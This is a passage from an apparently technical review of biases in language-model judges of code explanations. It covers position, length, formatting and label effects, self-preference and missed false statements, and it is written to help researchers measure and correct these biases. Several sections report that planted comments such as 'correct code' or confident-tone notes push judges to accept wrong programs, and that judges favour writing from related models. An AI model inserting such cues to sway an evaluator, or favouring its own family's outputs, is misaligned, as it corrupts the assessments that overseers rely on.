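This score measures only direction, so a judge can score close to zero and still be inconsistent. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often 16 of the judges changed their verdict after a swap. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The rate rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell by about two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so which pairs are hard depends on the judge.

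The study also shows that repeating a prompt does not test for position bias, because a judge can give the same biased verdict each time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had both the highest repeatability (0.992) and the strongest preference for one position (0.192). The researchers switched off built-in reasoning for seven of the judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models might behave differently with it on.

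Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found position bias of 0.04 or less in five judges and calls it negligible. But the two responses in each test pair were identical, and the judge could declare a tie. A judge only has to notice that the texts are the same to pass, so the test doesn't show how order affects its verdict on two different explanations of similar quality.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest position bias in a recent model. Three judges compared summaries of news articles in both orders and could answer "tie". The table counts the pairs, out of 1,000 in the main dataset, on which a judge changed its verdict after the swap.

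| Judge | Verdict changed | First text both times | Second text both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

On 794 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, in both orders. The same model scored only 0.041 in the test by Norman and colleagues, on a scale where these verdicts would put it at 0.4 or more. The two tests used different texts and different instructions. Zhang and colleagues' prompt allowed only a single letter with no reasoning, while Norman and colleagues recorded reasoning along with the verdicts. No experiment has separated the effect of the texts from that of the instructions, but a single-letter prompt is risky until the researcher has checked it by swapping the order of the summaries.

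### Order effects in a scoring rubric

Position bias could also affect pointwise scoring, where the judge sees only one explanation, because the prompt still lists the possible scores and the criteria in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether that order matters for six open models. The judges scored chat answers, stories and news summaries from 1 to 5, with a description of each score. The researchers ran every item ten times and rotated the list of scores so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge without position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time.

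On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Bias was generally lowest with three or five score levels and higher with two or nine.

In 58 of 60 tests where the judge rated several criteria in one reply, a criterion's score also depended on its place in the list. The largest shift from moving a criterion was 0.80 points in its average score on the five-point scale.

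These shifts can change which text wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidates per prompt by average score, once over rotated score lists and once over repeated runs with the usual list. The top candidate differed between the two rankings on 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed on 21 to 38%.

A judge may score code explanations differently when the rubric lists truth before clarity than when it lists clarity first. The prompt can state how important each criterion is, so the researcher is free to vary the order of the list.

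### What is known about the cause

The bias is a stable property of the judge and the task. Judges usually give the same verdict when the same comparison is repeated, which rules out chance as the main cause. Xu and colleagues also found that the bias stayed about the same when they varied the randomness of the judges' output, and that more reasoning effort did not reliably reduce it. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list made the bias somewhat stronger, so the list format is not the cause.

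Position bias comes partly from how language models process text. Most work from left to right, so the model can use the first explanation when processing the second, but not the reverse. The model also receives a signal that marks the position of each word. Shi and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that altered these components inside open models, and describe the method as effective in eliminating position bias. If it is, the bias depends on these components.

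It is unclear why a judge favours one position over the other. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same family and received the same prompts, but only the smaller one clearly favoured the first position. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preference changed with the task. Differences in training are a plausible reason, but nobody has traced a particular judge's preference to its training data. Soumik suggests that better instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, has reduced the bias in newer models. This is conjecture, and the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are evidence against a general decline.

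### Remedies and their limits

The remedy that needs the fewest judge calls is to judge each pair once, in random order. In the 200-function example, A's expected win rate is then 60%, the average of 69% and 51%. Individual runs will vary around this figure because the random order decides the winner on 60 functions, which adds a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The order must also be balanced, since A's expected win rate would rise to 61.8% if it came first in 60% of the calls. Judging each pair only once also doesn't show how often the verdict depends on the order.

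Judging every pair in both orders reveals the judge's inconsistency and balances the positions exactly, but takes twice as many calls. The extra calls might improve precision more if used on new functions. If the proportions in the example held for a larger sample, 400 functions judged once each in random order would give a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 for 200 functions judged in both orders. A sensible compromise is to swap the order on a few hundred pairs to measure consistency, then use the remaining calls on new functions if the judge is consistent.

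Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of a position, but the average contains no information about the explanations if the judge chose by position alone. A judge that always picks the first text gives every explainer one win and one loss on every function, so every win rate is exactly 50%. Llama 4 Scout came close to this on design documents. Its consistency was 0.12, so with inconsistent pairs counted as ties, its win rates could differ from 50% by at most 6 points on average.

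Partial bias has the same effect to a smaller degree. If the judge never declares a tie, then

averaged win rate = 50% + consistency × (win rate on consistent functions − 50%)

In the example, A wins 64.3% of the consistent functions, and 50 + 0.7 × 14.3 gives the same 60% as before. This shrinkage toward 50% can reverse a ranking. Suppose explainer C beats a baseline on 80% of its consistent functions, but the judge is consistent on only 30% of all functions. Explainer D wins 65% of its consistent functions, and the judge is consistent on 80% of all functions. The averages are 59% for C and 62% for D. A win rate near 50% can therefore mean that two explainers are equally good or that the judge could not tell them apart, and only the consistency figure helps to distinguish these cases.

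Counting inconsistent pairs as ties raises the same difficulty. The rule is fair when the two explanations are equally good, but if the judge overlooks the false statements in explanation B of `f` and picks whichever text comes first, the rule records a tie between a true explanation and a false one. Shi and colleagues note that treating inconsistency as a tie is practical but does not reduce the bias, and that discarding inconsistent pairs can leave too little data. In Soumik's test on 400 MT-Bench pairs, swapping the order and applying this tie rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

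Telling the judge to ignore the order barely helps with score lists, as in the pairwise test by Zheng and colleagues. Xu and colleagues found that the instruction lowered the strength of the bias only from 0.377 to 0.373 on their measure. Asking for step-by-step checks lowered it only to 0.347, while giving two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, lowered it to 0.249. Averaging over different orders of the list was more dependable. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%, because the judge mostly repeated the same biased score.

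Statistical correction estimates the bias and subtracts it. Zhang and colleagues start from the log-odds of a verdict, the logarithm of the probability that A wins divided by the probability that B wins. Let ℓ₁ be the log-odds when A comes first and ℓ₂ the log-odds when A comes second. Then

preference for A = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 4

bias towards the first position = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 4

The method needs each pair judged in both orders, because with only one order a preference for A looks the same as a preference for A's position. In the example, A's overall win rates of 69% and 51% have log-odds of 0.80 and 0.04, which give a preference of 0.21 and a bias of 0.19. Without the bias, A would win 60.3% of the time, almost the same as the simple average of 60%.

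The correction is more useful as a measure of how biased a judge is. Zhang and colleagues estimated a bias of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first estimate is compatible with zero. When two summaries are equally good, these biases favour the second by odds of about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1. The method assumes that each judge has one fixed bias, but Shi and colleagues found that the bias changes with the task. Zhang and colleagues' full model also combines the judges' verdicts with human ratings. On news summaries, estimating GPT-4o-mini's bias instead of assuming none raised the probability that the model gave to unseen judgements by about 14%. The gain was 71% on artificial data that fitted the model's assumptions. *DIAL* (2026) also estimates order effects separately from agreement with human preferences.

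Training can make the judge itself less sensitive to order. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Whitehouse and colleagues that rewards a judge both for reaching the correct verdict and for giving the same verdict in both orders. The reward for correctness is essential because a judge can be consistent but wrong. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer text would choose explanation B of `f` in both orders, despite its two false statements. Researchers who use a closed commercial model can't retrain it in this way or alter its internal components.

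## Preference for length, polish and the judge's own writing

Swapping the order of two explanations doesn't reveal whether a judge prefers longer texts, because the longer text is still longer when it comes second. A judge that chooses explanation B of `f` in both orders may prefer its length, or may have missed its two false statements. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call the second case a judgment error: the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to tell which text is better. They call it judgment bias only when a feature irrelevant to the task changes the verdict while the quality stays the same. To separate the two, they add features such as extra length or a confident tone to existing answers, and measure bias only on pairs that the judge ranked correctly before the change.

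Length is hard to treat this way because it is often part of quality. A warning that `f` is slow on large lists makes explanation A longer and, for many readers, better, whereas restating an earlier sentence only makes it longer.

### Padding and missing content

Soumik tested padded answers and shortened answers separately, using general questions and some about coding. For 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer and a longer version meant to add no facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. A fair judge should declare a tie or slightly prefer the shorter text. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length. A fair judge should choose the longer text in these pairs because it is better.

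The two results have to be read together because a judge that responds only to length chooses the longer text in both tests, while one that responds to content chooses it only in the second. The padding score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer text minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, reasoning and rubric | Complete answer chosen over the cut one, plain prompt |
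|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a padding score can be as large as 0.14. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore clearly preferred padding under the plain prompt, while the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are compatible with no preference. The test is also flawed because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the text counted as longer was the original, not the padded version.

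The prompt mattered as much as the choice of judge. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, GPT-4o and Claude shifted towards the longer text. Two of the criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, may reward length, but step-by-step reasoning without the criteria had almost the same effect on GPT-4o (+0.26). The longer prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so a stronger preference for length can accompany better agreement with people.

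A researcher can build the same test from code explanations. Two variants of explanation A would be:

> **Padded.** Returns the values in `xs` without repeats, keeping the first occurrence of each in the original order. In other words, a value that appears several times in the list will appear only once in the result.

> **Cut.** Returns the values in `xs` without repeats.

The cut version leaves out which occurrence is kept. This omission is much harder to notice than the removal of 60% of a long answer, so the high scores in the last column of the table do not guarantee that a judge would notice it.

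### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers can also correct for length after the judging. Soumik cites a method by Dubois and colleagues, the length-controlled win rate, which they developed for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. In its simplest form, the method fits a logistic regression to the verdicts on two explainers, P and Q:

log-odds that P wins = α + β × (length of P's text − length of Q's text)

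The coefficient β is the effect of each extra word, and α is P's advantage when both texts have the same length. With more than two explainers, each has its own strength, and α is the difference between the strengths of the two being compared. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, 1 / (1 + e^−α).

Suppose P and Q explain 200 functions, and only two length differences occur.

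| Length of P's text | Functions | P wins | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer than Q's | 150 | 105 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50 words shorter than Q's | 50 | 20 | 40% | −0.41 |

The raw win rate is 125 / 200, or 62.5%. Between the two rows, the log-odds rise by 1.25 over 150 words, so β is 0.0084 per word. At equal length the log-odds are −0.41 + 50 × 0.0084 ≈ 0.01, which gives a controlled win rate of 50.3% and removes nearly all of P's lead.

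That is the right answer if P's extra words are padding. But P's longer explanations might describe edge cases that Q leaves out, Q's longer ones might do the same for the other 50 functions, and the judge might prefer whichever text is more complete. The verdicts could be exactly the same, and the correction would then remove a real difference in quality. The regression can't distinguish the two cases because its only inputs are lengths and verdicts, so it treats the whole effect of length as bias.

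The method also needs the difference in length to vary between functions. If P's text were 100 words longer on every function, no calculation could separate P's advantage from the effect of length. In the example, no pair has equal lengths, so the 50.3% depends on assuming that every extra word has the same effect on the log-odds. That assumption is doubtful when one text is several times as long as the other.

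Length control is easiest to defend when both explainers had the same length instruction and a reader finds mostly repetition in the longest texts. Adding a measure of content to the regression, such as the number of correct statements in each text, would reduce the risk of removing real differences in quality. In any case, the raw win rate belongs beside the controlled one, along with each explainer's average text length.

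### What judges and developers reward in code

Another way to test whether judges overvalue a feature is to fit the same regression to people's choices and compare the coefficients. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, with a method they call TRACE. They collected about 500 recorded choices each from code completion inside an editor, instructed edits to existing code, and chat about programming. For each choice, a user had seen the outputs of two models and picked one.

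The researchers had 13 judges choose between the same outputs. Seven were general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and four were models trained as judges. These eleven judged each pair in both orders, could not declare a tie, and were instructed to ignore length and order. The other two were reward models, which score each text separately and so can't be affected by order.

Mittal and colleagues report two accuracy figures for each judge. The first covers only pairs on which the judge chose the same text in both orders. They don't define the second, but it must count inconsistent pairs as errors. Atla Selene 1 Mini, a small trained judge, scores 63.8% on the first measure in chat and 19.0% on the second. On an inconsistent pair, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so averaging the two orders could not produce a figure as low as 19.0%. A judge that guessed at random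 in each order would score 25% on the second measure.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of pairs with a usable and consistent verdict. The table shows the results for chat.

| Judge | Accuracy on consistent pairs | Accuracy on all pairs | Implied share of consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 1 (70B) | 67.4% | 24.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.8% | 27.8% | 42% |
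| GPT-5 mini | 65.6% | 57.6% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.5% | 52.4% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 49.0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 62.3% | 51.6% | 83% |

The paper's main result is that the best judges agree with people only 6 to 18 points more often than chance. The paper measures this accuracy on consistent pairs, but it compares judges with human raters in chat using accuracy on all pairs. In that comparison, the majority of the raters matched the original user's choice in 70.0% of cases, 12.4 points more than the best judge. On consistent pairs, the gap would be only 2.6 points. The human figure also comes from just 30 examples, so its standard error is about 8 points. The chat results therefore don't establish that people predict a user's choice better than a consistent judge does.

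To find out why judges and users disagreed, the researchers drew up ten rubric items for each setting. GPT-4o proposed items from sample pairs, three engineers wrote down their reasons for preferring one output over another, and a model merged the proposed items with the engineers' reasons. GPT-5.1 then scored which output in each pair, if either, better satisfied each item. It scored each pair in both orders, and the researchers set the score to neutral if it changed with the order. When they repeated the scoring, the two runs had a correlation of 0.91.

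These scores were the inputs to separate logistic regressions, one for the users' choices and one for each judge's. A larger coefficient means an item has more influence on the choice. In chat, the coefficient for "Code Explanation and Clarity" was higher for several judges than for users, by 0.355 for GPT-5, 0.328 for o3-mini and 0.303 for GPT-4o. For GPT-5, this multiplies the odds of choosing the better-explained answer by e^0.355, or 1.43, compared with the users' odds. Judges gave less weight than users to "Domain-Specific Detail and Technical Creativity", by 0.740 for o3-mini and 0.625 for GPT-5 mini.

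Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges in chat prefer longer code explanations and people prefer shorter ones. This goes somewhat beyond what they measured. The item describes clear, detailed explanations and does not count words. The difference between the two coefficients shows that judges gave explanation more weight than users did, but users may still have preferred the better-explained answer. The researchers also excluded prompts that mainly asked for an explanation and kept only pairs in which both answers contained code. The finding therefore applies to text accompanying requested code, where a programmer may well want less explanation than in reply to "explain this function".

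Across the three settings, the judges as a group differed significantly from people on 8 rubric items. The paper also lists 35 significant differences between individual judges and people on single items, but these are weaker evidence. With 13 judges and 30 items, there are 390 comparisons, so about 20 would cross a 5% threshold by chance. The test for individual judges also treats the users' coefficients as exact, although they come from only 500 choices. The direction of the differences depended on the setting. For edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave less weight than people to "Explicitness and Clarity", which includes documentation, while Skywork Critic gave it more.

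### Do people favour length too?

A judge that favours longer explanations may only be reflecting what readers prefer. In the study by Leinonen and colleagues, first-year students rated a correct one-sentence explanation less accurate than a longer one. If readers want more detail, correcting for length would make the ranking less useful to them.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, measured how far people share the judges' preference for longer answers. Human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers to general questions and requests for news summaries, in seven languages and on five criteria. Twelve language-model judges then compared the same pairs in both orders. With ties counted as half, people preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and judges in 64.9%. Measured from 50%, the human preference was about two thirds as large as the judges'. In English,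 the figures were 53.9% for people and 61.4% for judges, so the human preference was only about a third as large.

The table shows how much more often six of the judges chose the longer answer than people did, in percentage points.

| Judge | All languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +14.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +9.9 | +10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 |
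| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 | +3.3 |

Judges favor longer answers more than people do mainly when the two answers differ greatly in length. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. When people saw a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

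The most worrying result for code explanations concerns truthfulness. In English, people showed no preference for the longer answer, choosing it 50.1% of the time, but judges chose it 7.9 points more often. The judges seem to have rated answers as more truthful because they were longer. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that longer answers also differ in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Only one annotator labelled each pair, although a second person reviewed the labels.

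A panel of judges would not remove this preference, because ten of the twelve judges shared it. The five best judges also agreed with each other more than with the human annotators. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.46 among themselves and 0.28 with the annotators.

Human votes on a sample of the pairs allow a milder correction than full length control, but the votes have to come from the intended readers. In the example of P and Q, suppose length affects people's choices half as strongly as it affects the judge's. Subtracting the judge's excess, 0.0042 per word, leaves P with a win rate of 60.6% where its text is 100 words longer and 45.1% where it is 50 words shorter. The overall win rate is 56.7%, between the raw 62.5% and the fully controlled 50.3%.

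### Formatting, tone and labels

Formatting, like length, can make an explanation look better than it is. Soumik also gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Averaged over both orders of presentation, the score for preferring markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was closest to neutral at +0.10. On coding questions, Claude's score rose to +0.90, while GPT-4o slightly preferred prose (−0.15), but these figures come from only ten questions.

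Formatting can make a technical text easier to read, so some preference for it may be justified. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only about half the pairs. Four of the judges chose markdown 73 to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is large. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude, which is still a strong preference. Requiring one format from all explainers, or converting every explanation to plain text before judging, is safer. Either measure should keep names such as `xs` and `enumerate` recognisable as code.

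Labels can sway a judge even when the texts don't change. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment with the pairs of correct and incorrect code from CodeJudgeBench. The researchers added a note to the judge's prompt that described the two answers differently. They recorded how often the judge was right when the correct answer came first and when it came second. The table converts their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model for code, into the share of program-writing tasks on which the model chose the first program.

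| Note about the first program | Chosen when correct | Chosen when incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 61% | 56% |
| Has a confident, constructive tone | 93% | 92% |
| Is a refined revision of a draft | 87% | 83% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 76% |
| Comes from a well-known model | 66% | 61% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 64% | 54% |
| Is extended and highly detailed | 30% | 28% |

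With the note about a confident tone, the judge chose the first program more than nine times out of ten, whether or not it worked. The note about detail had the opposite effect, perhaps because it described the other program as concise and to the point, which can sound like praise when the task is to write code. This result does not contradict the evidence that judges prefer longer texts, because the note changed only how the programs were described, not how long they were.

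A larger GPT model was still swayed, but less easily. With the correct program first, its accuracy was 80% without a note and 70% when the note called that program extended and detailed. The note about a confident tone raised accuracy to 89%. This does not mean the model judged better, because the researchers tested it only with the correct answer in the favoured position.

Explanations sometimes contain such labels themselves, for example "Here is an improved explanation" or a remark about the model that wrote it. These phrases are easy to remove before judging, but the effect of tone is harder to remove because it runs through the whole text. Tripathi and colleagues found, using rewritten answers, that an assertive style can win a pairwise comparison without any label.

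The code that accompanies an explanation can also mislead the judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether programs were correct, one program at a time. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human solution. They removed all comments, then added one misleading element that didn't change what the program did. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted the Python programs.

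| Added to the program | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, incorrect | Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct | Gemini 2.0 Flash, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 37% | 80% | 37% |
| The comment "correct code" | 92% | 49% | 88% | 48% |
| A comment by a self-declared beginner | 80% | 29% | 76% | 32% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 61% | 18% | 69% | 24% |
| A function that is never used | 78% | 33% | 82% | 43% |

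Two words of self-praise raised the share of incorrect programs that GPT-4o accepted from 37% to about 50%. Comments that misdescribed the task made it reject nearly 40% of the correct programs. Adding an unused function had no consistent effect, as GPT-4o accepted fewer programs while Gemini accepted more. The judges were still affected by these changes when asked to write test cases before deciding.

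A misleading comment in the code gives neither explanation an automatic advantage, because both describe the same code. The judge could still favour an explanation that repeats the comment over one based on the code itself. Judging explanations of a sample of functions, with and without the functions' comments, would show whether this happens.

Training the judge may help when editing the texts is not enough. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had features such as extra length or a confident tone. They report that this reduced bias while largely preserving the judges' general ability.

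### Self-preference

If a judge comes from the same company as one of the explainers, it may favour that explainer's writing. A high win rate alone can't show this, because the explainer may simply be better. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared each judge with people and with six control judges from unrelated model families:

self-preference = (judge's rate − people's rate) − (control judges' rate − people's rate)

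Each rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge or the annotators preferred the related model's answer. On comparisons that every judge answered, the annotators' rate cancels out of the score. The score therefore shows how far a judge differs from the control judges, not whether it favours related models more than the annotators do.

Nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model had scores between +5.2 and +11.0 points. The table shows seven of the twelve.

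| Judge | Related model that wrote the answers | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers and GPT-4o-mini clearly disfavoured GPT-4's, so family membership alone does not explain these results. Length may explain part of the pattern, because the score does not adjust for it. GPT-4's answers, all in English, were on average the shortest of the five models'. They were disfavoured by GPT-4o-mini, which leaned most strongly towards long answers, and favoured by GPT-5, which chose the longer English answer less often than people did. GPT-4o-mini's own answers were in the other six languages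 and were on average the longest in each. Length does not explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which favoured older Claude models' fairly short answers although it generally preferred longer ones.

Self-preference was strongest for overall quality (+5.7 points on average) and naturalness (+5.3), and weakest for safety (+1.7). A judge is therefore more likely to favor its own writing when asked generally which explanation is "better" than when asked a question with a more objective answer.

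Hiding the explainers' names is not enough to rule out a preference for related models, because the annotated pairs in *PRIMEAPE* carried only the labels A and B. In the experiment with notes, the GPT judge's accuracy on program-writing tasks stayed at 80% when it was told that the correct program came from its own model family. If judges do favour related models, they probably respond to shared writing habits rather than to a stated author.

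The simplest protection against self-preference is to use a judge unrelated to any of the explainers. If that is impossible, the researcher can repeat a sample of the comparisons with judges from other families. For example, a GPT judge might give a GPT explainer a win rate of 62%, while two unrelated judges give it 55% and 57%. The 6-point difference from their average estimates self-preference, provided the judges favour length equally.

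## Whether the judge notices false statements about the code

A judge with no bias towards order, length or its own family's writing can still prefer explanation B of `f`, because it may not notice that two of B's statements are false. To notice this, it has to work out for itself what the code does. In most tests of this skill, models judge whether a program is correct, which is a related but different task.

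### What GPT-4-turbo understood of code

Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge whether 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python programs were correct. People had written some of the programs, and the same models had written the rest. Each judge saw a description of the task, the function's signature and one program. The researchers compared the verdicts with the results of running the programs' tests, after discarding tasks whose sample solution failed its own tests and tasks that an empty or dummy function could pass. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall.

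| GPT-4-turbo's verdicts | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 72% | 46% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Agreement with the tests (Cohen's kappa) | 0.21 | 0.10 |

GPT-4-turbo accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones, but only by 22 percentage points in Java and 11 in Python. A judge that guessed would accept correct and wrong programs equally often.

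The researchers also read a sample of the eight judges' mistakes. In 37% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong program, it had overlooked faulty behaviour. Many of the other cases resulted from an ambiguous task description (27%) or code that the judge could not see (32%). When a judge rejected a correct program, the most common reason (33%) was that it had invented a problem, either by objecting to a statement that was not in the program or by reporting that the program missed a requirement it met.

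A follow-up experiment tested whether the judges had understood the programs they judged correctly. It used 332 correct programs that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted. The researchers made two variants of each program. One had a bug planted by a mutation tool, and the other looked different but behaved the same, for example with a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy variants. It also rejected 21% of the equivalent Java programs and 36% of the equivalent Python ones, although it had accepted the originals. The judges did not rate the unaltered programs a second time, so some of these reversals may be random.

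GPT-4-turbo caught most planted bugs but accepted 35 to 50% of the programs that were wrong without a planted bug. A mutation tool changes one detail of a working program, whereas a model's own mistakes include leaving out whole features. A test that uses planted errors may therefore make a judge look better than it is.

### Newer judges

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 small programming tasks. They asked five judges whether each program met the task description, using three prompts. The judges had to give only a verdict under the first prompt, a verdict followed by an explanation under the second, and a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program under the third. The table shows the results of two judges on HumanEval and MBPP, two well-known sets of Python tasks.

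| Judge | Prompt asks for | Wrong accepted, HumanEval | Correct rejected, HumanEval | Wrong accepted, MBPP | Correct rejected, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 2% | 26% | 4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict, explanation | 0% | 59% | 0% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | Verdict, explanation, fix | 0% | 73% | near 0% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Verdict | 2% | 26% | 7% | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Verdict, explanation | 1% | 34% | 7% | 56% |
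| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Verdict, explanation, fix | 1% | 36% | 5% | 62% |

These judges rarely accepted a wrong program, but they rejected many correct ones. GPT-4o is from the same generation as GPT-4-turbo, so these results probably differ from those of Crupi and colleagues more because of the programs and prompts than because the judges were better.

Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o much stricter. GPT-4o gave its verdict before the explanation, so the instruction itself must have caused the change. In 48% of the false rejections that came with an explanation, the five judges claimed there was a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an example that would show it. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that didn't exist.

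A judge told to list every false statement in an explanation may also list some true ones, and a longer explanation contains more statements that it could wrongly list. Running the prompt on explanations that people have checked, and counting the true statements the judge lists as false, would reveal this problem before the main comparison.

Predicting a program's output is closer to what the judge has to do with `f`. The judge can reject B's claim about the last occurrence only if it works out that `f` turns `[1, 2, 1]` into `[1, 2]`. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested output prediction on CRUXEval, a public set of short Python functions with inputs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both predicted 99% of the outputs correctly. The researchers then rewrote the functions without changing their behaviour, or gave the variables unrelated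 names. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to about 76% in both cases, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 96% after rewriting and 98% after renaming.

New inputs for the original functions had a similar effect. With ten new inputs per function, GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time, but it got all ten right on only 56% of the functions, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro and 83% for GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model. GPT-5.2 may have scored nearly perfectly on the published version partly because it had memorized the benchmark. Spiess and colleagues also used each model's default settings, which may have let GPT-5.2 reason less than GPT-5 Nano.

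All three models were worse at predicting errors. When an input made the function crash, GPT-5.2 named the right exception 15% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5 Nano 72%. The prompt asked for an output value, which may have discouraged the models from answering that the function returned none. Explanations often include statements such as "raises an error if the list is empty", so these are worth checking separately.

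Irrelevant material in the prompt can also lower accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, a GPT judge picked the correct unit test from a pair 77% of the time, but 63% when the prompt included distracting text. The strongest judges available at the end of 2026 are newer than all of these models and may do considerably better.

### Errors planted in summaries

The closest test with false statements in the text itself uses code summaries. *ReFEree* first looked at the errors models make unprompted, by sorting those that human annotators found in three models' summaries of 100 functions. Of these errors, 35% misdescribed what the code did, 33% added a purpose or context that the code did not support, and most of the rest were wrong types (15%) or wrong names (14%).

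They then had ChatGPT write long summaries of 1,825 Python and 230 Java functions, with at least one false sentence in each. Language models proposed a label for each summary, from 1 (highly inconsistent with the code) to 5 (highly consistent), and three annotators corrected the labels. The table shows how well several methods, all using GPT-4.1-mini, matched the corrected labels. Each figure is the average of three correlation coefficients.

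| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole summary (G-Eval) | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| The same, with related code from the project | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Each sentence checked separately | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Each sentence checked, with related code (*ReFEree*) | 0.46 | 0.48 |

In Python, neither change helped much alone, but the two together did. A judge of explanations should therefore see both the code and the functions it calls.

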